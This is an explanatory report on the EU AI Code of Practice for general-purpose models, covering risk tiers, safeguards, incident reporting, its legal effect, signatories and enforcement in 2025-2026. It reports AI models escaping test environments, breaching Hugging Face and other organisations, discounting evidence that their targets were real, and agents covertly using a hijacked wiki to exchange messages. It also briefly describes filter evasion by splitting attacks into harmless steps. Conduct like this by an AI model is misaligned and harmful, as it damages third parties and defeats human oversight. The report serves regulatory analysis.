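The developer also chooses the size of the margin. If the 20 networks are a random sample of possible targets, a score of 9 is consistent with a true success rate from about 26% to 66%. Norda's margin of two networks, or 10 percentage points, is small compared with that uncertainty. Norda could run more tests or choose a wider margin, but the chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

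Norda does have to commit to its tiers early. The AI Office saw them in March, before anyone knew what Heron would score. Norda can still move the line to 15 in May, but it would have to change the framework, explain the change in a log and send both to the Office. A change three weeks before a release would look suspicious. The tiers therefore limit a developer most when it sets them before testing and the Office compares successive versions.

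If Norda finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. This is the strictest promise in the chapter, but the developer decides when it applies.

### Safeguards and security

Under Commitment 5, Norda must add safeguards that hold up against people trying to defeat them. The chapter lists eight kinds, including cleaning training data, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and releasing the model to a few customers first. These are examples, so Norda may choose others. It installs its filters and asks its testers to get around them. The testers still get Heron to break into two networks. Norda assesses the model again and decides it can release Heron.

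Commitment 6 is about the theft of a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. A thief can use them to run a copy of the model without the developer's filters. Norda must decide which attackers it will protect Heron against. The code's third draft set a minimum based on a standard by the research organisation RAND, but Freshfields points out that signatories now define their own security goal.

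Developers are not entirely free to choose this goal, however. It has to cover insiders and "non-state external threats". Under the glossary's definition, a developer should expect a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also plan for a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack.

The security appendix is the most concrete part of the chapter. Norda must, for example, keep a register of every device that stores Heron's parameters, encrypt the parameters, run background checks on staff who could reach them, and review access rights at least every six months. It may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

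### The model report

Norda gives the AI Office its model report under Commitment 7. The report describes Heron and how Norda expects people to use it, and explains in detail why Norda considers Heron's risks acceptable. It must also state what would invalidate that explanation. Norda might write that its decision depends on outsiders not finding a way around the filters.

The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model did in each test. Random selection is a useful check because a developer that chose its own examples could leave out the alarming ones. The AI Office can ask for more examples. The report also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and Norda's plans for developing Heron over the next six months.

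The Office must receive the report by the time of release, without redactions unless national security laws require them. If it believes Norda is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 working days for the rest. Either way, the Office doesn't have time to read the full report before the public can use the model. Under the chapter, it can examine a well-documented release decision afterwards but has no part in making it.

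Norda must update the report when its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and otherwise every six months while Heron is among its most capable models. It can skip the six-month update in some cases, such as when it will release a more capable model in less than a month. If Norda deliberately changes Heron in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version to customers.

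### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 is to divide four responsibilities among the company's directors, managers and staff. The chapter offers a model arrangement, and a company that follows it, adapted to its own risks, counts as having met this measure:

| Responsibility | Who could hold it at Norda |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board |
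| Managing the risks of each model | The heads of research and product |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | A chief risk officer with no role in research or product |
| Assuring the board that it all works | The head of internal audit |

The arrangement makes the people who profit from a release responsible for its risks, and has someone else oversee their work. A chief risk officer who also ran product development would have to challenge their own decisions about when to launch.

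Companies have apparently found this difficult to apply. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It also compares the text with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a detailed checklist. Until then, companies that had signed in 2025 had to work out much of this themselves.

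The commitment also requires Norda to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". The chapter's suggested signs of such a culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns.

The code treats not punishing employees who report risks to the authorities as another of these signs, rather than as a separate promise. EU whistleblower law also applies, but the chapter's chairs thought it left gaps. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, they asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for reporting AI risks.

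### An incident after release

In late August, a gang uses an agent built on Heron to break into a company that supplies software to hospitals. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser. On 6 September, the victim tells Norda that Heron was involved.

Commitment 9 sets the deadline for a first report according to the harm:

| What the model helped to cause | Days to report |
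|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

The deadline runs from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement, or has good reason to suspect it. Norda therefore has until 11 September, however long the gang had already been in the network. If hospitals had permanently lost equipment, Norda would have had only two days. If they had cancelled a week of operations and then recovered, Norda could argue that the disruption was not irreversible and that the five-day deadline still applied.

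Norda's first report gives the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. Norda then sends a further report at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved. The final report must explain the root cause and is due within 60 days after Norda has taken corrective measures, so by 14 December if it takes them on 15 October. Under the chapter, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to send one.

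Norda must also ask whether its reasons for accepting Heron's risks still hold, which they probably do not if the gang got past the filters. It then has to update the model report "within a reasonable amount of time", a surprisingly loose deadline compared with the others.

Deciding whether an incident is serious is still partly a matter of judgement. The AI Act is not entirely clear about how grave an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The code adds categories and deadlines, but most of the categories also depend on the word "serious". Companies do not have to file a separate report on a near miss, which could have led to a serious incident but did not. If the software company had stopped the gang at the last moment, the AI Office might have heard about it only months later, when Norda next updated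 its model report.

### Records and publication

Commitment 10 covers the records the AI Office may want to see later. Norda must keep detailed descriptions of Heron, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and records of incidents for at least five. It must also be able to show how it made its main decisions and why it chose one method over another.

The public gets much less information. Norda initially judges whether it needs to publish a summary, and it may remove commercially sensitive details. A researcher who suspects that Norda set its cyber tier too high may therefore be unable to find out where the tier begins.

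### Agents built on a model

The break-in shows a problem with the whole sequence. Norda tested Heron with ordinary hacking tools, but the gang's agent ran 200 copies of it at once and gave them stolen passwords. The company that sold the agent software has not signed the code, and the safety chapter applies only to models, not to products that other companies build from them.

The chapter partly addresses this problem. Norda must consider the software that others can foreseeably build around Heron and the computing power they will use to run it. It must test Heron with tools that match those it plans to offer and those it knows people use with similar models. It must also update its report if Heron's use changes materially. But these duties all depend on what Norda can foresee or find out, and customers may not tell Norda how their agents work.

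*Regulating AI Agents* traces the problem to the Act. Its drafters assumed that a model has clear limits when it reaches the market, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. The article argues that agents undermine all three assumptions and widen the gap between what a developer and its customers know.

One of its examples is a series of experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. The system performed much better in Anthropic's offices once it had better models and a second agent as its "CEO". At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were small, but a developer that had tested the agent only in its own offices would have badly misjudged how it behaved elsewhere.

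In the article, the code compares favorably with the Act on misuse. The Act contains little about people who misuse agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse. Norda's filters are one example of these measures. They work regardless of which company's agent sends the request, but are less effective when an agent splits an attack into hundreds of steps that each look harmless.

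### Use before release

Norda's engineers start using Heron in April to write code for its successor. By then Norda has run only the short tests. The full assessment, the outside evaluation and the model report are due only before or at release, so a developer that kept its best model for internal use might never have to complete them.

Some of the code's wording supports the opposite reading. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to stop using a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The glossary's definition of "use" includes the developer's own use. Norda must also describe in its model report how it has used Heron to develop other models, so the AI Office should learn of the engineers' work by June.

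The rules are much less clear for a model that never reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, argues that this exclusion leaves room to doubt whether the Act's duties apply to such models. The code cannot easily fill the gap, because its glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over any other reading. If an unreleased research model is not a "model" under the Act, it is probably not one under the code either.

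In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the EU's rules might not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blamed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A duty that depends on whether a model has been released is a weak safeguard, since an unreleased model that escapes can do as much damage as a released one.

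### What counts as the state of the art

Signatories promise "state-of-the-art" frameworks, tests and risk estimates. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks. There are few such providers, so they largely set the standard that each of them has to exceed.

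Suppose every developer tests its models on about 20 simulated networks, and a university then publishes a method that uses 500. The new method is arguably the state of the art, in which case Norda should adopt it. But Norda could reply that nobody has yet shown the larger test predicts real attacks better. The chapter names no one to settle such disputes in advance. Norda has to keep a written justification for its choice, which the AI Office can ask to see.

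In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Martino Lena objects that developers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing without having to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism is only partly fair to the code, because signatories must explain to the AI Office why they decided to release a model. It is stronger when applied to public disclosure, because Norda can leave most of that explanation out of its published summary.

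The drafters chose flexible terms rather than naming particular tests, which would have made the chapter date faster. They told readers to interpret these terms in light of the chapter's purpose and "in accordance with any AI Office guidance". The Office can therefore tell developers how many networks to test, how wide a margin to leave or who counts as independent, without amending the code.

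## What signing the EU code proves in law

Keeping every commitment in the EU code is good evidence that a company complies with the AI Act, but the code's own statement of objectives says it is not conclusive. Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on a code to "demonstrate compliance" with its duties on documentation and copyright until a harmonised standard is published. Article 55(2) gives providers of the most advanced models the same option for their safety duties. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

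### What the Commission found adequate

Suppose Norda, the invented developer that signed the code, wants to show that it properly assessed the risks of its model Heron. The Commission has settled that the code covers the duty to assess risks, but Norda still has to show that it did what the code asks and that this was enough for Heron.

The European Commission endorsed the code on 1 August 2025, the day before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, in an opinion finding that it meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55 (CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). The opinion covers all twelve commitments, of which one is on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety. The AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the code separately, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined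 General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025).

The Commission made this adequacy assessment only three weeks after the final text was published, and its own AI Office had organised the drafting. The assessment covers the text and does not certify any signatory. Norda still has to show that it did what it promised, using its safety framework, model report and internal records.

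Even then the Commission could decide that Norda should have done more. If the AI Office thinks Norda's safety margin of two simulated networks was too small, the two sides would have to argue about what "appropriate" means in the code. Norda would be in a stronger position where the code is specific. If Norda gave its outside evaluators the 20 working days that the code suggests, the Commission would have to explain why a period it had found adequate was too short for Heron.

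### Why this is not a presumption of conformity

Signing the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity. Article 53(4) of the AI Act grants that presumption only to companies that meet a harmonised standard. EU legislators wrote in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant it. Some accounts overstate the code's legal effect. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), a legal analysis from the drafting period, states that signatories can use their adherence as a presumption of conformity once the AI Office has judged a code adequate.

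The difference affects what each side has to show. If a harmonised standard required developers to test hacking ability on 100 simulated networks and Norda had run that test, Norda could show the Commission the result, and the Commission would have to prove that Norda had broken the law anyway. With only the code to rely on, Norda has to explain why testing on 20 networks was enough, and the Commission can weigh that explanation against any other evidence. In both cases, the Commission must still find an infringement before it can impose a fine.

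The code is also meant to be temporary. Once a harmonised standard covers the same duties, providers can apparently no longer rely on the code under Article 53(4). Norda would then have to adopt the standard or show that its existing measures are an adequate alternative.

### What the 2026 regulation removed

Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Nemitz and Oueslati wanted the Commission to use this power as leverage.

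The Act did not define "general validity". *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compared it with German labour law, under which the state can extend a collective agreement to employers that took no part in negotiating it. On that reading, the Commission could have imposed the code on every provider. The paper also considered a narrower reading, based on EU data-protection law, under which approval would have extended only the code's territorial reach.

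The 2026 regulation settled the argument by removing the power to give a code formal approval. The legislators reasoned that a code with so little legal effect did not need it. Providers may now rely on any code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The drafting is slightly inconsistent, since Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code although the approval procedure no longer exists.

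The change weakened the Commission's position towards companies that refuse to sign, because it can no longer threaten to impose the code on them. It can still adopt "common rules" under Article 56(9), but only if there is no finished code or the AI Office finds the code inadequate. As long as the present code counts as adequate, a developer that refuses to sign is bound by the Act's general wording, not the code's details. For instance, it must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it has not committed to the code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach.

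### A signatory and a company that refused

Vesla, an invented rival of Norda, chose not to sign the code. It releases an equally capable model on the same day, and both models are in the systemic-risk class. The table compares what the two companies can expect, based mainly on the European Commission's answers to questions about signing.

| | Norda (signed) | Vesla (did not sign) |
|---|---|---|
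| Duties under the Act | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 |
| Summary of training content | Published on the AI Office's template | Published on the AI Office's template |
| Main evidence on safety | The framework and model report that the code prescribes | A report on its own measures, with reasons why they satisfy the Act |
| Comparison with the code | Not needed | Expected, for instance as a gap analysis |
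| Focus of supervision | Whether Norda keeps its commitments | Whether Vesla's measures are adequate at all |
| Requests for information or access to the model | Probably fewer | Probably more, throughout the model's life |

A gap analysis compares what a company does with what the code asks. Part of Vesla's might look like this:

| The code | Vesla's practice | Vesla's explanation |
|---|---|---|
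| Independent evaluators test the model, usually for at least 20 working days | A separate team of Vesla's own staff tests it for 40 days | Staff know the model better and have more time |
| First report on a serious cybersecurity breach within 5 days | First report within 10 days | Later reports contain fewer mistakes |
| Encrypted storage of the model's parameters | The same | No gap |

Vesla has a reasonable case on the first row, because the Act itself does not require outside evaluators. But the AI Office may ask how the team can be independent of managers who want to release the model. Vesla's case on the second row is weaker, because it would have to explain why ten days is not an undue delay when its competitors have agreed to five.

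The Commission presents a gap analysis as one way for Vesla to explain itself, so Vesla could choose another. But it would struggle to avoid comparing its practices with the code, which is the only detailed set of measures the Commission has declared adequate. If Vesla's practices match the code closely, the analysis will be short, but Vesla will have gained little by refusing to sign. If they differ a lot, it will have to defend each difference.

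### How closely the AI Office will question each company

The Commission's reason for sending Vesla more requests is that the AI Office will know less about how Vesla complies. Suppose both companies retrain their models in September to make them better at finding software flaws. Norda has promised to update its model report after any significant change, so the Office will hear about such a change without asking. Vesla has made no such promise, so the Office may need to ask what changed and whether Vesla repeated its tests.

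Some of the extra questions therefore cover information that signatories volunteer. The total work may not differ much, but Norda knows in advance what it must write and when, while Vesla has to wait for questions. The AI Office has begun sending formal requests for information, so this difference in treatment now exists in practice.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* raised the opposite worry, that regulators might concentrate on signatories. A strategic developer could refuse to sign because it expected the AI Office to start with companies that had broken their promises. The worry has some merit. Checking whether Norda reported a breach within five days takes much less work than deciding whether Vesla's whole approach is adequate, so an Office with few staff might check the easy cases first. The Commission's plan to send more requests to companies like Vesla would counter this, provided it has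 enough staff to read the replies.

Signatories also get a say in how the code is applied, through a Signatory Taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Vesla is not a member, but the taskforce's work may influence what the Office regards as adequate for everyone.

### What happens when a signatory breaks a promise

Suppose Norda sends its first report on the break-in involving Heron on 14 September, eight days after learning of it and three days after the code's deadline.

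Norda has broken the code, but the Commission cannot fine it for that alone. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) that the code creates no legally binding obligations. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the Act
- fails to answer a request for information or documents, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
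- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested
- refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate

The Commission would therefore have to show that eight days was an "undue delay" under Article 55. Norda's signature would make that easier, because by signing Norda had accepted that five days was feasible. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests that signatories may face additional penalties for violating their commitments, but Article 101 contains no such penalty.

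Vesla also risks a fine each time it receives a request for information, because the Commission can fine a provider for a late or misleading answer even if its model is safe. A company that expects more requests needs staff who can answer them accurately.

### How the signature counts towards a fine

When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. According to the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 101, it must also take into account commitments the provider made in a code of practice.

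Lawyers usually read this as a reason to reduce a signatory's fine, but the Act does not specify a discount or require the effect to be favourable. Suppose Norda and Vesla commit the same infringement, for which the Commission would normally fine each €200 million. If it took 10% off for Norda's efforts to follow the code, Norda would pay €180 million. If Norda had signed and then ignored its commitments, it would have little claim to a reduction, and the Commission could more easily show negligence.

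The Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so below that the cap is €15 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60 billion | €1.8 billion | €1.8 billion | 3% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
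| €20 million | €600,000 | €15 million | 75% |

The small company's maximum is 25 times what it would be under the percentage alone. By contrast, for fines under Article 99, which covers AI systems rather than general-purpose models, the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 regulation extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger, but did not add a similar rule to Article 101.

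A fine of 75% of turnover is very unlikely, since the Commission must keep fines proportionate and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them, though it can also increase them. Still, a company with €20 million in turnover has much more to fear from the ceiling than one with €60 billion, and is less able to pay lawyers to write a gap analysis. On paper, signing should therefore appeal most to small providers.

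### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral AI from Europe. The Commission listed xAI separately as having signed only the safety chapter.

Many articles give a figure of 26, which was correct when the code was new. Kroet (2025) reported it on 1 August 2025, and the European Commission's list three days later had 26 names as well as xAI. The number then changed as follows:

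| Date of the list | Full signatories | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | The original list |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA joined, and re-inventa replaced Re-AuditIA |
| August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta joined, and eight small signatories disappeared |
| September 2026 | 21 | None |

The eight that disappeared from the list included Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing. The Commission gave no reason on the list. They may have withdrawn, or they may not have been eligible, since only providers and potential future providers of general-purpose models can sign. They disappeared in the months before the Commission's enforcement powers began, but there is no evidence that one caused the other.

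For safety, the number of signatories matters less than whether the companies with the most advanced models have signed the code. One leading developer refusing to sign leaves a much larger gap than eight small companies leaving.

### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta is the most prominent Western developer that refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in July 2025. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act.

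The second argument has some basis, as Vesla's gap analysis illustrates. But a company can exceed the legal minimum without harming its legal position, and the Commission's finding that the code covers the Act's duties does not mean that the law requires every measure in the code.

The first argument, that signing creates uncertainty, is harder to defend. Signatories do face uncertainty, because the AI Office can issue guidance on loose terms such as "state of the art" after they have signed. But a company that refuses probably faces more, because it has to satisfy the same Office without an agreed list of measures. Refusing makes more sense if the company objects to particular measures or expects that the Commission will not insist on them.

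The large Chinese developers have not signed either. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the non-signatories, and none of them was on the Commission's list in September 2026. Their reasons are less clear than Meta's. The Act applies to them too if they put models on the EU market, and an open-source licence does not exempt the most advanced models.

### Partial signing, leniency and withdrawal

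xAI's choice means that it can use the code as evidence for its safety duties, but must find other ways to show that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. In those two areas it is in Vesla's position.

Article 56 allows providers without systemic-risk models to limit their adherence to the duties in Article 53. It does not mention providers that accept only the safety chapter, as xAI did, but the Commission has accepted xAI's partial signature anyway. This is sensible for safety, since signing one chapter commits xAI to more than refusing to sign would. The drawback is that companies can choose the chapters they find least burdensome.

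A provider without a systemic-risk model can also volunteer for the safety chapter, but it must then specify which of its models it will treat under it.

The first signatories had only a few weeks to prepare, so the Commission promised that the AI Office would not necessarily find them in breach if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. The Office would instead assume good faith and help them. The Commission gave the example of cybersecurity defences, which a company cannot rebuild in three weeks.

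The Commission set no end date for this leniency. It said it was being lenient because the code had only just come out, but that would be a poor excuse for a company that signed in 2025 and was still not encrypting its models' parameters in 2027. The Act also remains in force while the Commission is lenient about the code.

A signatory can withdraw at any time, but withdrawing does little to help a company that has already started reporting. Suppose Norda withdraws on 31 May, the day before it releases Heron, to avoid sending the AI Office a model report in the code's format. It would still have to meet Article 55 and would have to explain by other means how it does so. The Office would also have Norda's safety framework from March and could ask why the company no longer wished to follow it.

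Signatories do not automatically accept changes to the code. The AI Office plans to review it at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign the new text. This protects companies from commitments they never agreed to, but it also gives them another chance to bargain, because they could decline to sign a stricter version.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

The EU also uses a code of practice for AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required machine-readable marks on such content and visible labels on deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made or altered with AI. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to add the marks. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content sets out how to comply, and the Commission assesses its adequacy under the same procedure it uses for the general-purpose model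 code.

Many more organisations signed the EU transparency code for AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports more than 180 signatories, and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) reports around 190.

The main reason is probably that more organisations were eligible. The code for general-purpose models is for companies that develop them, or may do so in future. The marking code is also open to companies that use generative AI and to makers of marking and detection tools. Its signatories include the airline Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari and the energy company Iberdrola. There are thousands of such companies in Europe, so its 180 signatories may be a much smaller share of those eligible than the other code's 21.

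According to the European Commission, Meta signed the marking code, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Its refusal to sign an earlier code in 2025 was therefore an objection to what that code asked for, not to codes of practice in general. Marking an image is a narrower task than assessing whether a model could help someone attack a hospital, and it reveals less about how a company develops its models.

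### Whether the code is still voluntary

The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the code as voluntary but adds that providers who do not follow it may face heightened scrutiny. Some developers would say this pressure means the code is not really voluntary.

The case for calling the code voluntary is that refusing to sign is not an infringement, and the Commission cannot fine Meta for it. A company can sign one chapter, leave whenever it likes or meet the Act in its own way. Its duty to explain itself comes from the Act and would exist without the code. Since the 2026 regulation, the Commission cannot turn the code into a general obligation either. A company that does not sign may have to answer more questions, but that does not force it to sign.

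The other answer is that the code influences companies whether or not they sign. Vesla has to compare its own practices with a code it rejected, and the institution that judges the result also oversaw the drafting, declared the code adequate and can impose fines. A small provider may lack the resources to argue its case, so signing may be its only practical option even if it considers some of the commitments unnecessary.

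Signing is legally voluntary, but some companies can afford to refuse more easily than others. Meta can pay for a long dispute over whether its own methods are adequate, while a company with €20 million in turnover probably cannot. This is awkward for a safety code because the companies best able to refuse are often those with the most powerful models.

The pressure to follow the code will depend on what the AI Office accepts as an alternative. If the Office asks Vesla only for the information it needs to judge compliance, the extra questions are a reasonable consequence of choosing a different method. If it rejects Vesla's measures merely because they differ from the code, it makes the code compulsory in practice, although Article 53(4) expressly allows other adequate means.

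## How the EU code has worked in practice since 2025

The AI Office spent the code's first year in talks with developers and sent its first formal questions in August 2026. It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' computers. By early December it had not fined anyone or opened formal proceedings against either company.

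| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models take effect, and a year of dialogue begins |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to demand information, test models and impose fines |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| October 2026 | The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
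| November 2026 | The Commission presses both companies for more detail |
| 4 December 2026 | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

### A year without sanctions

During the first year, when the Commission could not yet impose fines, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers to improve how they assess and reduce risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signatories could also use the taskforce that the Office chairs to discuss how to apply the code. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, describes the approach as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

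The Commission's description gives no example of a practice that a developer changed because of these talks, so outsiders cannot tell how much the talks achieved.

One disagreement became public in spring 2026, when EU officials wanted to examine Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, because the invitation came at short notice, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

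The EU was not fully prepared either. When OpenAI made its offer, officials had not yet decided which EU body would use the access, according to the news site The Decoder. Anthropic later offered ENISA access to Mythos. Still, a year after the code came out, the Commission depended on a signatory's goodwill to examine a model it was worried about. The code's outside evaluators could not replace the Commission's own examination, because the developer chooses them.

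### The first formal requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent letters titled "Simple request for information" to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

The Office asked all of these companies about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Office chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Only 21 companies had signed the code's copyright chapter, so at least ten of the companies it questioned had not.

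Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Virkkunen said some such developers did not get these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This fits the Commission's promise that companies that volunteer information will get fewer requests.

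### Whether companies had to answer

The requests are based on Article 91 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 91*), which lets the Commission ask for the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

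The AI Act required providers to answer the letters, although the title could suggest that answering was optional. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for silence. EU competition law, unlike the AI Act, treats a "simple request" differently from a formal decision. The Commission can fine a company for a wrong or misleading answer to a simple request but not for ignoring one, and it needs a formal decision to compel a reply.

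Companies that refused to sign the code have the same duty to answer. Mätzler infers from the letters that the Office expected every provider to have signed by then or to be meeting the aims of the three chapters in another way.

### What signatories have published

Most of what signatories write under the code goes only to the AI Office. The public record consists of safety frameworks, summaries, and the companies' own descriptions of what they do. For example, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation of how its work on safety, security and transparency matches the code. The report appeared on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began and ten days after OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. Such an account can show that a company has a procedure for each commitment, but not that the procedures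 work.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most could have improved a lot by borrowing from their competitors. But these companies had written frameworks after the Seoul summit of 2024, and the scores are better evidence of where they started than of the code's effect.

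The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* allows a rough comparison over time. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asks outside experts to grade companies in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and openness. One edition came out in July 2025, when companies were deciding whether to sign the code, and the next in December.

| Company | Signed the code? | July 2025 | December 2025 |
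|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C− | C |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | D | D |
| Meta | No | D | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D |

Signatories had better grades than the other companies, but they had them before they signed. Two of the three full signatories then improved by one step, while DeepSeek improved by more without signing any part of the code. This comparison covers only five months, the indicators changed slightly between editions, and a company with an F has more room to improve. Still, the grades provide no evidence that signing made a company safer.

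The record on training data is worse. Developers have had to publish a summary of training content since August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. A year after the duty took effect, many developers had published only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv. This is one of the easiest duties for an outsider to check, yet formal letters were still needed to pursue companies that had not published a summary.

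### The incidents of summer 2026

The break-ins were the first serious test of the code's rules on loss of control, security and incident reporting.

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had got into its systems, but it did not know which model the agent used. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agent had used OpenAI models that had escaped from a test (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Euractiv reported that OpenAI also notified the EU under the AI Act. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack a week later, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement.

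Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. The company described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly by discounting evidence that the targets were real.

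A third case was less destructive but took longer to come out. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and Reuters established that its leadership had known for weeks. The company then sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Regnier would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

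The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the code requires developers to report within five days. In the wiki incident, nobody stole anything or suffered measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied, even though a regulator would want to hear early about agents acting outside their developer's control for two months.

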